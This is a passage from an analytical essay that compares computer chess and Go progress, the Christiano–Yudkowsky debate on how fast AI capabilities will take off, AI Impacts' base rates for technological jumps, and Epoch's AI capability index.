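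Chess programmers had a workable design from the 1950s, and it got stronger as computers got faster. Go programmers had to wait for Monte Carlo tree search and then for neural networks, so their progress depended more on new methods. This fits Thompson and colleagues' finding that ratings followed computing power much more closely in chess than in Go.

A late start can also shorten the time programs take to pass through the human range. Brundage points out that extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. If DeepMind had begun ten or twenty years later, he suggests, faster computers might have taken the same algorithm from amateur to superhuman play in one step. In Atari games, programs were near human level only around 2014 and 2015, and by March 2016 their mean score was about six times the human level. The 49 years it took in chess are therefore a poor guide to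 fields where serious work begins when computers are already fast.

### What Go implies about sudden progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky use the same game records to argue about whether general AI will arrive gradually enough to give years of warning. Christiano thinks it probably will. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the four-year doubling to come first.

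AlphaGo is one of Yudkowsky's main examples of abrupt AI progress. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in two years. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's abilities growing so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.) AlphaGo Zero reached that level with a simpler design than its predecessors and without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky concluded that abrupt gains don't require an AI that improves itself.

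In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. He drew the more general conclusion that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the effect.

In a discussion with colleagues, Christiano attributed the jump to how little people had invested in Go before. To predict AlphaGo Zero, he would have looked at how ratings rose with research spending and estimated the effect of replacing a single programmer with a large team. He expects companies to spend so much on the technologies behind general AI that few opportunities for similar jumps will remain. He accepted that this argument assumes the spending comes before drastic change, and said he would give it little weight if that change came as early as 2025.

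The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, instead regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had several that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting methods and linear regression. But most software combines many tools in complicated ways, and Hanson expected the same of any AI able to do most of the work in an economy. He therefore considered one more tool weak evidence that a small team could overtake everyone else.

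### Testing the arguments on chess and Go

Comparing chess and Go supports Christiano's view. DeepMind used nearly the same method in both games, yet he estimates that it put Go about ten years ahead of its trend, while AlphaZero put chess only one or two years ahead. Since the effects differed so much, the new ideas can't fully explain the jump in Go.

Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for generality in chess, not the strongest possible engine. That may explain AlphaZero's small lead. But the developers of Leela and Stockfish then worked for years to get as much strength as possible from neural networks, and Stockfish's lead over its old trend peaked at two to six years.

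The games differ in more than the effort spent on them. Classic search suited chess much better than Go, and draws shrink any lead in chess. Shogi also fits Christiano's explanation, since its engines had received less work than chess engines and AlphaZero's lead over them was larger. But three games are too few to separate the effect of effort from the other differences.

Chess also gives Yudkowsky some support. Stockfish's developers were already testing thousands of changes a year when a network design from shogi gave them two to four years of progress in one release. Heavy investment seems to have made jumps smaller but not eliminated them.

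Language models are a better test of Hanson's view than board games, which can't really test it because he already accepted that a single tool can win at a narrow task. The same general models now play chess and poker and write computer programs, which is some evidence that each problem doesn't need a separate solution, although they play chess far worse than Stockfish.

Christiano's argument also depends on measuring effort before a jump occurs. When he and Yudkowsky later discussed EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, Yudkowsky thought that its reported results, if true, contradicted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. Unless they agree beforehand on how much work a field has received, one of them can always explain a jump by calling the field neglected.

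### How common jumps are in other technologies

Both men also rely on examples from outside AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin among Yudkowsky's examples, and computers, ships and world output among Christiano's. It warns that there are enough possible comparisons to support any conclusion. The record for ships could support either side, depending on the curve fitted to it.

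A count across many technologies is less open to this kind of selection. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Those numbers fall to 16 and 12 if we include only jumps from a clear earlier trend.

The base rate for these clear hundred-year jumps also depends on the unit:

| Unit | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
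| New data points that were such a jump | 1.4% |
| Jumps per trend per year | 0.1% |

At 0.1% a year, a given trend would have about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade. The 32% figure is too high for a decade because it covers each trend's whole history, which for some trends spans centuries. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

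The type of measure matters too. AI Impacts found ten-year jumps in 13 of 16 measures of a product's features, such as the size of ships, but in only two of six measures of how well a product serves its main purpose. None of those six had a hundred-year jump. This pattern fits Christiano's view that engineers tend to steadily improve what they are aiming at, while other features can change abruptly. A game rating resembles the second type of measure, since the purpose of an engine is to win. But six measures are not many, and Go seems to have had a ten-year jump or come close to one.

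AI Impacts also studied AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the error rate, but had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

Some trends also became permanently steeper around the time of a jump. The flight speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956, when it jumped by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at that rate, and by 129 miles per hour a year afterward. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A forecaster who looked only for jumps would miss these changes in the rate of progress, which mattered more in the long run.

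### Applying the method to Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines each model's results on many tests into one score. Like an Elo rating, the score can be used to compare the oldest and newest models even when they have few tests in common. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

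This is a change in slope. At a rate 90% above the old one, the record gains another 0.9 years on the old trend each year. By September 2026, the lead would have been a little over two years. It would reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold 11 years after the faster rate began.

The latest figures show that the faster trend has held, with no further break. The top score was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. At 15 points a year, a gain of 17 points should take just under 14 months, and it took 13. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

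The index has some of the same weaknesses as a rating list. Its scores depend on which tests it includes, just as ratings depend on the pool of opponents. It also doesn't hold computing power constant, so the steeper slope could reflect more computing power as well as better methods. Analysts who choose the date of a break after seeing the data tend to overstate the change, so the steady rise since the break is more convincing than the 90% figure.

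An index that rises steadily can also hide sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 might produce a minor research paper, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society. Game ratings show a milder version of this. At 54 points a year, an engine needs about 15 years to go from scoring 9% against a fixed opponent to scoring 91%, but in the years before that it loses almost every game.

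### Where games are a poor guide

Go and chess have rules that a computer can apply perfectly, so a program can work out the exact position that follows from any move. It can also practise as much as its owners can afford. The rules determine who has won each game, at no cost and with no room for dispute.

Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but notes that people needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He doubts that the real world contains enough hard-to-learn information to hold back an AI that learns that fast. This is a fair challenge to the view that human experience is a lasting advantage. But some information takes time to produce no matter how fast the learner is. A drug trial, for example, may need months to show whether patients benefited, regardless of how much computing power is available.

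Programming and formal mathematics are closer to games because a computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof automatically, so an AI can practise on millions of problems. The score is less reliable in programming, because faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests. In management or politics, people may disagree for years about whether a decision succeeded, so an AI has little feedback to practise with and forecasters have no rating to extrapolate.

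Ratings also don't measure the delay between developing an ability and using it. A chess engine's rating rises as soon as it starts winning, while a self-driving car needs government permission to carry passengers. Yudkowsky expects such delays to keep AI's effects out of economic statistics for a long time, so Christiano's four-year doubling might never appear even if AI's abilities improved smoothly.
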